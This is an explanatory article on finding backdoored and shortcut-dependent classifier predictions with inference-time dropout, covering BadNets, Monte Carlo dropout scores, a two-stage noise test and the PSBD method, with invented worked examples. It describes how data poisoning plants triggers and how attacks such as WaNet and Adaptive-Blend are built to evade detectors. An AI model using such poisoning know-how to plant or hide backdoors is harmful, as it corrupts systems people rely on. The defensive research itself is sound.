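# Detecting backdoored and shortcut-dependent predictions with dropout at inference time

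## Backdoors, shortcuts and dropout: what the method works with

Dropout-based detection is a way to find neural network predictions that rest on the wrong evidence. A defender runs the network many times on the same input, switching off a different random set of its units each time, and measures how much the answer varies across these stochastic forward passes. This variation can reveal two faults that ordinary accuracy tests miss. One is a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker plants in the network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. Answers that rest on a backdoor often vary suspiciously little. The other fault is a shortcut, a cue that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but not in general.

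Most of the research concerns classifiers, networks that assign an input, usually an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. The input passes through layers of units, and each unit computes a number from the previous layer's outputs. The softmax, a final step, turns the last layer's numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

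In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration of a backdoor on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random portion of the training images, brightened a single pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a false label. Then they trained an ordinary network on the enlarged set. Training reinforces features that lower the error, and the bright corner predicted the false label perfectly because that corner was dark in every original image. The network learned to classify an image by its digit when the corner was dark and to give the false label when the corner was bright.

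The pattern in the corner is the trigger. Inputs that contain it are called triggered inputs, and all others are called clean inputs. The target class is the label that the attacker wants for triggered inputs. The poisoning rate is M/N, where M is the number of training examples the attacker has altered and N is the total number of training examples. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that poisoning rates of 1% and 5% were the most common in experiments.

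Two measures describe how well the attack works: the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that set off the backdoor, and clean accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on clean inputs. An attacker wants both to be high, since a drop in clean accuracy would give the attack away. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. At most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the false label. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, so testing on ordinary held-out images would not have revealed the backdoor.

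The same method worked on photographs of American traffic signs. With a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger and "speed limit" as the target class, the network labelled 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, so a defender could not have caught the error by looking for low-confidence predictions. The researchers also found three groups of units in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign networks that were active only when the trigger was present. Dropout acts on units, so detection with dropout depends on where in the network the trigger's signal sits.

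Attacks differ in ways that affect how hard they are to detect. The digit example is a dirty-label attack because the attacker changed the labels, whereas the poisoned examples in a clean-label attack keep their correct labels. A trigger can be static, meaning the same on every input, or vary between inputs. Gu and colleagues assumed a malicious contractor who runs the whole training process, but in much of the later work the attacker can only add examples to the training data.

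### Shortcuts

A network can learn a bad rule without any attacker. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The word is also commonly used for the cue that such a rule relies on. In the paper's toy example, a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network sorted the images by position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched shape.

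Shortcuts closely resemble backdoors, because in both cases a simple cue can determine the label whatever else the image contains. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes both in one formal framework. It divides input features into those that are relevant to the task and those that are not. A correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. In this framework, a trigger is an extra feature that the attacker adds to the inputs, and its correlation with the label holds only in the poisoned dataset.

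Shortcuts differ from backdoors in two ways that matter for detection. First, nobody planted the shortcut, so there is no attacker's list of affected inputs to check a detector against. Second, the cue may be partly valid, whereas a backdoor trigger such as a yellow square carries no information about speed limits. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the classifier did reasonably well until it was given scans from new hospitals.

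A trigger is either present in an input or absent, but a network can rely on a shortcut to varying degrees. When it labels a cow in a meadow, it may be using the grass, the cow, or some of each. Whether a cue is legitimate also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of the background in a bird photograph, which is a spurious cue for sorting birds by their bodies but a relevant one for sorting them by habitat.

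### Dropout, and the case for leaving it on

Dropout sets the output of each unit in a layer to zero with probability p, independently of the other units, and draws afresh on every pass. The probability p is the dropout rate. If $h_j$ is the output of unit j, dropout replaces it with

$$h'_j = \frac{m_j}{1-p}\,h_j, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p. \end{cases}$$

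Dividing by 1 − p, the usual rescaling, compensates for the dropped units, so the average of $h'_j$ over many draws equals $h_j$. At p = 0.2, a unit whose output is 2 gives 0 in one pass out of five and 2.5 in the others, which averages to 2. The variance, $h_j^2\,p/(1-p)$, still grows with p, and the detectors use this noise.

The meaning of p varies between papers. *Multi-Level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (Pim and Pryer, 2026) uses the convention above. Other papers use p for the probability of keeping a unit, so their 0.9 is a dropout rate of 0.1. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a detection paper, is ambiguous. It calls p the dropout rate but defines the mask to equal one with probability p, which would make p the probability of keeping a unit. Its results are consistent with p being the dropout rate, since clean images change label more often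 as p rises.

Dropout was first used to improve training. It turns off random units at every training step, so the network cannot depend on one fixed combination of them and overfits less. Engineers normally switch dropout off at inference, when the finished network is in use, because users want the same answer each time for the same input, and because a single pass through the full network roughly matches the average of many thinned ones. Nothing else needs to change, because the rescaling was already done during training.

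In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) gave a reason to leave dropout on at inference time. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights have a probability distribution, the posterior, which reflects how closely the training data determine them. A prediction is an average over that distribution. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for networks of useful size, so a common method, variational inference, picks a simpler family of distributions and tunes it to be as close to the posterior as possible. Gal and Ghahramani chose a family in which each weight matrix is a fixed matrix with some columns set to zero at random, so sampling from it is the same as applying dropout. They showed that tuning this family leads to the objective that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, already minimises.

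Anyone who has trained a network with dropout has therefore already fitted an approximate posterior, and can sample from it by leaving dropout on at inference time. Monte Carlo dropout uses the average of k such passes as the prediction and their spread as its uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, shows that the spread can reveal uncertainty that a single pass misses. A small digit classifier made 100 dropout passes on each of twelve progressively rotated images of a 1, and its label changed from 1 to 5 to 7 as the rotation increased. For the images labelled 5, the softmax probability could be high on a given pass, but across the passes it ranged from nearly zero to nearly one.

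Pim and Pryer stress that the distribution over dropout passes is not the exact Bayesian one, and that its uncertainty can be badly calibrated, depending on factors such as the architecture and the dropout rate. The Bayesian argument also assumes that the network was trained with dropout. Li and colleagues trained their networks without it and added dropout layers afterwards, so their passes are not draws from a fitted posterior. The passes are better understood as a stress test that damages the network at random and checks whether its prediction changes. Such a test can still work very well as a detector, but experiments have to justify it because the Bayesian argument doesn't apply.

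### Four scores from the same passes

In this invented example, a traffic-sign classifier labels an image "speed limit" with dropout off. A defender then runs the same image through the classifier k = 4 times with dropout on.

| Pass | Speed limit | Stop | Warning | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | speed limit |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | speed limit |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | stop |
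| 4 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | speed limit |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | speed limit |

The standard deviation of the top-class probability measures how much the confidence in that class varies from pass to pass. The deviations from the mean of 0.70 are 0.20, 0.10, −0.40 and 0.10. Their squares average 0.055, and the square root is 0.23. (Dividing by k − 1 instead of k gives 0.27, a noticeable difference because there are so few passes.) The calculation must use the same class in every pass. Taking the highest probability in each pass, whichever class it belongs to, would give 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.80, with a standard deviation of only 0.09, and would hide that pass 3 gave a different answer.

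The label-change rate is the share of dropout passes whose label differs from the label without dropout. Here it is 1/4. Li and colleagues call such a change a prediction shift, and they call its rate over a whole dataset the shift ratio. They also define a more detailed score, Prediction Shift Uncertainty, based on how much confidence the original label loses when dropout is turned on.

Predictive entropy measures how evenly the mean probabilities are spread over the classes:

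$$H = -\sum_c \bar P(c)\,\ln \bar P(c),$$

where $\bar P(c)$ is the mean probability of class c. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and with three classes it can reach ln 3, about 1.10. In the example it is −(0.70 ln 0.70 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.746.

Mutual information subtracts from this the average entropy of the single passes:

$$I = H - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H_i.$$

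The four passes have entropies of 0.394, 0.613, 0.791 and 0.613, with an average of 0.603, so the mutual information is 0.746 − 0.603 = 0.143.

The subtraction separates two kinds of doubt. If all four passes give exactly 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for a second image, its predictive entropy is also 0.746, but its mutual information, standard deviation and label-change rate are all zero. The network is unsure about this image, but equally so on every pass. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, call doubt aleatoric when it comes from noise in the data, as with a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, and epistemic when it comes from poorly determined weights. Mutual information is designed to isolate epistemic doubt. They also showed that the variance of the probabilities, summed over the classes, is the first term in a series expansion of the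 mutual information. For the first image, that sum is 0.11, not far from its mutual information of 0.143. The standard deviation therefore tracks much the same thing as mutual information, the more principled score. Predictive entropy differs from both because it can be high even when all passes give the same probabilities.

### Three detection tasks

"Backdoor detection" covers three different jobs, and a method that does one of them well need not do the others.

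A defender who has a dataset but does not trust it can look for poisoned examples by training a network on the data, scoring every example and removing the suspicious ones. Li and colleagues work on this task. They assume the defender fully controls training but does not know the trigger, the target class, the poisoning rate or whether the data is poisoned at all. The defender also has a small set of clean, unlabelled images for reference.

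Inputs to a deployed model have to be flagged while the model is in use. *TED++* (2025), which presents a detector for this task, compares this kind of detection to a firewall. The model may come from a third party, and its training data may be unavailable. Flagging also has to be quick, and each additional dropout pass adds computation for every input, including harmless ones.

Each dropout score describes a single input, so it does not directly show whether the model has a backdoor. A defender who has only clean images may never trigger the backdoor, and so may have no triggered prediction to examine. Detecting a backdoored model therefore requires a further step that combines many scores into one decision, without flagging models that have no backdoor.

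Results on one task need to be checked before they are applied to another. A network has already fitted its training examples, including the clean ones, so Li and colleagues expected it to be more certain of them than of clean images it had never seen. A threshold that separates clean from poisoned training data could therefore be wrong for new inputs.

### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input a score and flags the inputs whose score falls on the suspicious side of a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggered inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. If a test set holds 50 triggered and 950 clean images, and the detector flags 45 of the triggered images and 19 of the clean ones, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 2%. The same definitions apply to the training-data task, with poisoned and unpoisoned examples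 in place of triggered and clean inputs.

Both rates depend on the threshold, and loosening it raises both. The AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR as the threshold varies, does not depend on any single threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Suppose two triggered inputs have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean ones have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The triggered input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

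A researcher using dropout scores must also decide whether high or low variation counts as suspicious. If predictions vary less on triggered inputs than on clean ones, low variation is the warning sign, and a detector that flags high variation would have an AUROC below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.1 means that the score separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order.

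## Why triggered predictions often survive dropout, and where raw variance fails

An early security use of dropout passes was to detect adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an ordinary input plus a small perturbation, which an attacker computes for that one input so that an honestly trained network mislabels it. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) flagged inputs whose predictions varied unusually widely across passes. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same dropout test to backdoors, but flagged inputs whose predictions varied unusually little.

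### When high variation is suspicious

For each image, Feinman and colleagues made k = 50 passes at a dropout rate of 0.5 and computed

$$U = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat y_i^{\top}\hat y_i \;-\; \bar y^{\top}\bar y,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the list of class probabilities on pass i and $\bar y$ is the mean of these lists. U is the variance summed over the classes, which was 0.11 for the traffic sign in the earlier four-pass example. An image counts as adversarial if its U exceeds a threshold.

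They tested the score on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using networks trained with dropout. For five attacks, they counted how many adversarial images had a higher U than the originals.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM: one large step | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM-A: many small steps, stopping once the label changes | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM-B: the same small steps, continuing well past that point | 60.7% | 4.0% |
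| JSMA: large changes to a few pixels | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| C&W: an optimised change to a few pixels | 98.5% | 92.9% |

BIM-A and BIM-B differ only in when they stop, but they give opposite results on CIFAR-10. Only 4.0% of the BIM-B images varied more than the photographs they came from, so a detector that looks for high variation would miss nearly all of them. Feinman and colleagues added a second measure, which estimates how close an image's outputs in the last hidden layer are to those of training images with the same label. Together, the two measures reached an AUROC of 0.954 on the BIM-B images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that the dropout score alone caught 75% of C&W images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR, but an attack aimed at the score then evaded it.

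The sign can therefore reverse without any backdoor. BIM-A and BIM-B differed in how far the attack pushed the image into the wrong class, and the usual explanation for backdoors relies on the same distance.

### Distance from the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a network's top two classes tie. A random change to the network moves this boundary slightly, and the inputs closest to it change label first.

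Jin and colleagues argue that backdoor triggers move inputs farther past the decision boundary than adversarial perturbations do. An attacker making an adversarial example looks for the smallest perturbation that works on that image, so the result lands just across the boundary. A backdoor trigger has to work on every image, including those deep inside their own class, and a fixed trigger strong enough for the hardest images moves the others far past the boundary. The attacker also controls some of the training data, so training shifts the boundary to suit the trigger.

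*MDTD* (2023), another detector of triggered inputs, tested the distance claim. The researchers added random noise to the pixels to estimate each image's certified radius, the size of the largest region around the image in which the label stays the same. They compared 200 clean and 200 triggered images for each of six triggers on five datasets. The triggered images had the larger average radius in 29 of the 30 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.015 for clean images and between 0.308 and 0.893 for triggered ones. The exception was a nearly invisible trigger on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, where triggered images averaged 0.239 and clean ones 0.308.

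Some of that gap may come from weak classifiers. The average clean radius was 0.005 on CIFAR-100, where the clean network was right 56% of the time and many clean images probably lay near a decision boundary anyway. The average radius was largest on GTSRB and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where accuracy was close to 90%. Robustness to pixel noise also may not carry over to the noise that dropout adds to a network's units.

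*Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* found that images carrying the trigger are also harder to turn into adversarial examples. When a perturbation did change the prediction, the network was likely to predict the image's true label.

### Triggers are easy to learn

Another explanation comes from how quickly networks learn poisoned examples. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, using nine different attacks, and tracked the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) separately on clean and poisoned examples. The loss fell faster on the poisoned examples in all nine attacks. It was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data) for six of them, and fell more slowly for the other three, SIG, FC and LBA. Raising the poisoning rate made the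 loss on poisoned examples fall faster.

Triggered predictions often survive dropout, probably because one trigger accompanies the same label every time, whereas clean images of a class differ from one another and some are hard to classify. More poisoned examples also strengthen the association between trigger and label. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), the average margin (the chosen class's lead over its rivals) grew with the number of poisoned training examples for triggered inputs but stayed constant for clean inputs.

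Neither finding guarantees that the finished network will be more confident on triggered inputs than on clean ones. Li, Koren and colleagues note that many clean examples also have a low loss after about 20 epochs of training. In language models, triggered predictions can even be the less confident ones. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) examined a backdoored model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, and in its final layers the highest probability was clearly larger for clean reviews than for poisoned ones. That experiment did not use dropout.

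Both explanations cover how strongly a network favours the target class, but not how many units this depends on. That number also matters because dropout removes units.

### A toy model

The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. It has two classes, and each unit in one layer casts a vote for or against the predicted class. The margin is the sum of the votes. If unit j casts a vote of $v_j$, dropout with the usual rescaling leaves the average margin at $\sum_j v_j$ and gives it a variance of

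$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j v_j^2.$$

For a clean image, 60 units each add 0.2 to the margin and 50 each subtract 0.2, so the margin is 12 − 10 = 2. At p = 0.5 the factor p/(1 − p) equals 1, so the variance is 110 × 0.04 = 4.4 and the standard deviation is about 2.1. The label flips when the margin falls below zero, which is slightly less than one standard deviation below its average. Under a normal approximation, that happens in about 17% of passes.

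Now the attacker adds a trigger worth 12 votes for the other class. The network switches to that class and favours it by 12 − 2 = 10 votes. With dropout off, the margin and the prediction are the same however the 12 votes are distributed.

Suppose 100 units carry 0.12 each. They add 100 × 0.0144 = 1.44 to the variance, which raises the standard deviation to 2.4. The margin of 10 is more than four standard deviations above zero, so the label flips in about 2 of 100,000 passes.

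If a single unit carries all 12 votes, dropout removes that unit in half of the passes. Without it, the network predicts the original class about 83% of the time. In the other half, rescaling doubles the unit's vote to 24 and the label doesn't change. The flip rate is therefore 0.5 × 0.83, or about 41%. This triggered image varies much more than the clean one, so a detector that flags low variation would rank the clean image as more suspicious.

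A little redundancy changes that. If two units share the trigger equally, the label flips in 21% of passes, slightly more often than for the clean image. With three units, it flips in 10%, so the triggered image is steadier than the clean one.

The sign of the effect therefore depends on how redundantly the network encodes the trigger and on how strong the trigger is. If a trigger adds only 4 votes, spread over 100 units, the margin is 2 and the prediction flips in about 17% of passes, the same rate as for the clean image.

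The standard deviation of the margin is misleading in the redundant case, since it is higher for the triggered image (2.4) than for the clean one (2.1). The triggered prediction looks more stable only after the softmax. For the clean image, which has a margin of 2, going from one standard deviation below the margin to one above raises the predicted class's probability from about 0.48 to 0.98. For the triggered image, which has a margin of 10, the same step changes the probability only in the fourth decimal place. Low variation in the probabilities can therefore mean that the prediction is far from the decision boundary, even though the underlying units are just as noisy.

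The dropout rate determines which inputs a detector can tell apart. The next table adds an adversarial image that is barely across the decision boundary, with 56 units supporting the wrong class and 54 opposing it.

| Input in the toy model | Flips at p = 0.1 | Flips at p = 0.5 | Flips at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial image, margin 0.4 | 28% | 42% | 46% |
| Clean image, margin 2 | under 1% | 17% | 32% |
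| Trigger spread over 100 units, margin 10 | about 0% | about 0% | 2% |
| Trigger in one unit, margin 10 | 10% | 41% | 55% |

At a dropout rate of p = 0.1, the adversarial image changes label noticeably more often than the clean image and the image with a redundant trigger, whose labels both stay stable. At p = 0.8, the clean image changes label often enough to distinguish it from the image with the redundant trigger. The image with a one-unit trigger changes label more often than the clean image at every rate, so it looks more like an adversarial example.

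Real networks have many layers, and their units do not simply add up votes. The model shows only that the same backdoor, with the same success rate when dropout is off, can produce either sign.

### Directions and units in a real network

How redundantly a trained network stores its trigger is a separate question that only experiments can answer. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied backdoored vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them. They ran pairs of images through the network, one clean and one with the trigger, and averaged the differences between its internal outputs. The result was a direction, a list of numbers showing how much the trigger raises or lowers each output on average.

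This direction largely controlled the backdoor. Across 33 models, adding it to the internal outputs for clean images sent 93.7% of them to the target class on average. Erasing it from the weights cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Only one attack, a blended trigger on CIFAR-100, survived the erasure.

However, Karayalçin and colleagues point out that features in a transformer need not line up with its individual units. A direction can have small values on hundreds of units, as with the redundant trigger in the toy model, or have nearly all of its length on one unit. Dropout would affect these two cases very differently, but the experiments did not include dropout or count the units involved.

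They do help to explain why triggered images resist adversarial attacks, since the attack had to cancel the trigger's effect before the label changed. Perturbing triggered images produced changes in the later layers that opposed the trigger direction. On CIFAR-100, about 20% to 50% of the perturbed images returned to their original class.

The location of the trigger's signal also varies with depth. With fixed, visible patterns, the networks kept the information in separate patches until fairly late layers. With stealthier triggers, they gathered it earlier into the single summary position used for the final prediction. Dropout may therefore act on a widely spread signal at one depth and a concentrated one at another.

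### Jin and colleagues' two-stage test

Jin and colleagues began with a different form of model mutation, adding random noise to the weights of the fully connected layers. These are the layers near the output in which every unit receives input from all units of the previous layer. They made 100 altered copies of each network and ran 500 each of clean, adversarial and triggered images through them. Adversarial images changed label most readily and triggered images least readily.

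That ordering suggested a two-stage test. The first stage adds a small amount of noise and classifies an input as adversarial if its label changes too often. The second stage adds much more noise to the remaining inputs, enough to change the labels of most clean images, and classifies an input as triggered if its label stays the same. A sequential test determines when the defender has seen enough noisy copies.

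With weight noise, the AUROC for separating triggered from clean images was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.82 on GTSRB, and 0.97 and 0.81 on two face recognition networks. The true positive rate was only 80% to 90%, because some triggered images also lay close to the boundary.

The researchers then used the same procedure with dropout on each fully connected layer instead of weight noise. The dropout rates below are for the second stage, which looks for triggers.

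| Dataset | Network | Trigger | Dropout rate | Triggered images steadier than clean ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | LeNet, 4 layers | White square | 0.75 | No |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | LeNet type, 8 layers | White square | 0.8 | Yes |
| PubFig (celebrity faces) | VGG-16, 16 layers | Square | 0.5 | Yes |
| PubFig (celebrity faces) | VGG-16, 16 layers | Watermark over the whole image | 0.5 | Yes |

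Dropout worked particularly well on the two VGG-16 networks. On MNIST, triggered images were as sensitive to dropout as clean ones, so the test could not distinguish them. Jin and colleagues attribute this failure to the simplicity of the MNIST network, in which the backdoor affects only a few units. They argue that VGG-16 is so large that dropout leaves the affected units' influence intact.

Network size alone does not explain the pattern well. The MNIST network has about 414,000 trainable parameters and the traffic-sign network about 572,000, whereas each VGG-16 has about 122 million. The test failed on the MNIST network and succeeded on the traffic-sign network, although the two are close in size. They also differ in depth, dataset and number of classes, and four backdoored models are too few to show which property matters.

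In the same MNIST network, weight noise made triggered images easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.93, but dropout left them undetectable. If only distance from the decision boundary mattered, both kinds of noise should have worked. Weight noise disturbs every connection but removes no unit, while dropout can delete a unit that carries much of the trigger's signal. The contrast fits the toy model, in which two units sharing the trigger give a flip rate close to the clean image's. Jin and colleagues did not count the units that carried the trigger, so this explanation is an inference.

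In the table, a dropout rate of 0.5 sufficed for the face networks, but the traffic-sign network needed 0.8. This makes the rate hard to choose in practice, because a defender who has no triggered images cannot test several rates and keep the one that best separates triggered from clean images.

### Raw variance on poisoned training data

Jin and colleagues counted label changes. To find poisoned training examples, Li and colleagues first tried a simpler score in *PSBD*, the standard deviation of the top class's probability across dropout passes. They expected this probability to vary least for poisoned training images, because triggers are so easy to learn, more for clean training images, and most for clean validation images.

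They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. In the two main experiments, they poisoned 10% of the training data. The validation set held 2,500 clean images. They saved the network after every epoch and compared the three groups' average standard deviations throughout training.

One attack, BadNets, here used a small checkerboard in the corner of the image. The poisoned images had a much lower average standard deviation than both clean groups, and the gap became stable later in training. The other attack, WaNet, warps the whole image slightly instead of adding a visible pattern. Its poisoned images sometimes varied as much as the clean ones, or more, even though the attack success rate was 95.5%. A trigger can therefore be reliable when dropout is off and still give no clear signal in the standard deviation.

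Further experiments gave similarly mixed results. Under most of the other attacks, predictions on poisoned images varied clearly less with dropout, on average, than predictions on clean training images. But they varied slightly more under Adaptive-Blend at a 1% poisoning rate. This attack mixes a faint picture into the whole image and is designed to make poisoned examples resemble clean ones inside the network.

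The failures on WaNet and Adaptive-Blend may be due to cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct label. The WaNet attacker added two for every poisoned example, and the Adaptive-Blend attacker added one. Cover samples teach the network that the trigger does not always mean the target class, which should weaken the association. In the toy model, a weaker trigger brings the flip rate back to the level of a clean image even when many units share it. However, the pilot study did not isolate this effect, and Adaptive-Blend also had a much lower poisoning rate than the other attacks.

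Li and colleagues explained the WaNet result differently. They suspected that dropout had not damaged the ordinary image features enough, so clean predictions were still too stable. A higher dropout rate might have helped, but they saw no way to choose it without knowing about the backdoor. Instead, they borrowed a step from another detector and multiplied the pixel values of every image by three before the dropout passes. They hoped this would disrupt the ordinary features and leave the trigger working.

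Scaling achieved the first half of the plan under most attacks. Predictions on clean training and validation images both varied more than before, and their average variances nearly matched. That would help a defender, who has to use validation images as a stand-in for clean training data. But for WaNet, the gap between clean and poisoned training images became even smaller. For Adaptive-Blend and Label-Consistent, a clean-label attack, predictions on poisoned images now varied only slightly less than those on clean ones. Scaling also added another setting that the defender would have to choose blindly.

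Even the successful cases are weaker evidence than they may appear, because the comparison used group averages and a detector has to classify individual images. Poisoned images can have a much lower average score than clean images even when many individual scores overlap.

The standard deviation also gives the same score to an image that almost never changes label and one that almost always does. Suppose a network is nearly certain on every pass, but predicts a label other than the original on a share f of them. The standard deviation of its confidence in the original label is then about $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, which is 0.14 when the label changes on 2% of passes, 0.5 at 50%, and 0.14 again at 98%. The 98% case cannot occur in the toy model, because rescaling preserves the average margin, but in a real network strong dropout can push clean images consistently into another class. Li and colleagues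 then measured whether the original label survives and how much confidence it loses, and attributed the losses to a "neuron bias" towards particular classes.

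## Measuring the confidence lost under dropout: the PSBD method

Li and colleagues developed Prediction Shift Backdoor Detection (PSBD) after the standard deviation proved unreliable. PSBD compares the model's confidence in its prediction for an image with dropout on and with dropout off.

A defender uses PSBD to search a training set for poisoned examples, in five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data, normally without dropout.
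2. Add dropout layers to the finished network.
3. Choose a dropout rate with the help of clean validation images.
4. Measure how much confidence each training example loses under dropout.
5. Flag the examples whose loss is below a threshold taken from the validation images.

### Adding dropout to a finished network

The defender deliberately trains on the poisoned data, because the network has to learn the backdoor before its predictions can reveal which examples are poisoned. Li and colleagues used a ResNet-18 from late in training, when it fitted the data best. In most experiments they trained without data augmentation, which randomly crops or flips training images. They used augmentation only for the Adaptive-Blend attack and for all experiments on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. It helped these attacks reach a success rate above 85%, and on Tiny ImageNet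 it also made detection much more accurate.

The position of the dropout layers matters. ResNet-18 consists mainly of eight residual blocks. Each block computes a correction, adds it to the block's input, and applies an activation function that sets negative sums to zero. Li and colleagues put dropout between the addition and the activation function, where it acts on the whole sum, including the input carried around the block. Every signal therefore passes through eight dropout layers in a row, and at p = 0.7 each layer removes 70% of the values it receives.

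Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks*, call this practice dropout injection, and call dropout that was also used in training embedded dropout. They studied networks that predict a number instead of a class. Because injected dropout has no influence on the weights, the network doesn't learn to tolerate missing units as it would if trained with dropout, and its predictions deteriorate quickly as the rate rises. At very low rates, the predictions vary too little to reflect the network's real errors. Only a narrow range of rates is useful, and even within it Ledda and colleagues recommend multiplying the variance by a correction factor, the average ratio of squared error to variance.

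PSBD applies no such correction and works far outside that range. At its target dropout rate, about 80% of the dropout passes on clean images change the original label, so their spread can't be interpreted as Bayesian uncertainty about the original prediction. PSBD uses the rapid deterioration itself as its signal, and requires only that predictions deteriorate less on triggered images than on clean ones.

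### Prediction shift and Prediction Shift Uncertainty

If $\hat y(x)$ is the label of image x without dropout and $\hat y_i(x)$ is its label on dropout pass i, the shift ratio of a dataset D, or its overall rate of prediction shifts, is

$$\sigma(D) = \frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat y_i(x)\neq \hat y(x)\right],$$

where |D| is the number of images and the bracket counts 1 for a shift and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues used k = 3. With 2,500 validation images that makes 7,500 passes, and a shift ratio of 0.8 means that 6,000 of them changed the label.

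The shift ratio helps to choose the dropout rate, but it is too coarse for judging single images. Some clean images keep their label under dropout and still lose much of their confidence. Prediction Shift Uncertainty (PSU) measures that loss:

$$\mathrm{PSU}(x) = P_c(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P_c^{(i)}(x).$$

Here c is the label the network predicts without dropout, $P_c(x)$ is its confidence in c without dropout, and $P_c^{(i)}(x)$ is its confidence in c on dropout pass i. An input with a low PSU is suspicious.

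The following numbers are invented. The network has a backdoor whose target class is "airplane", and the second image is the first one with the trigger added.

| Image | Original label | Confidence without dropout | Confidence in that label on three passes | Mean | PSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | frog | 0.98 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Triggered frog | airplane | 0.99 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
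| Clean ship | ship | 0.96 | 0.65, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

For the clean frog, the mean confidence over the three passes is (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.05)/3 = 0.03, so the PSU is 0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95. For the triggered frog, the PSU is 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02. The standard deviation over the passes is 0.016 for both images, so the older score could not separate them. The clean ship never changes its label, but its PSU still shows a considerable loss of confidence.

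In the abstract of the version published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, Li and colleagues describe PSU as "the variance in probability values", but the formula gives a mean loss of confidence. Unlike a variance, which averages squared deviations, PSU can be negative. This happens when dropout makes the network more confident in its original label.

PSU also depends on the network's confidence without dropout. A confidence of 0.5 can fall by at most 0.5, whereas a confidence of 0.99 can fall by nearly twice as much. A clean image can therefore have a low PSU just because the network was already unsure about it.

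### Choosing a dropout rate without knowing the attack

Without triggered images, a defender cannot directly measure which dropout rate best separates them from clean images. Li and colleagues instead compare the shift ratio of the clean validation images with that of the whole suspect training set. They look for a dropout rate at which the validation ratio is about 0.8 and the difference between the two ratios is as large as possible.

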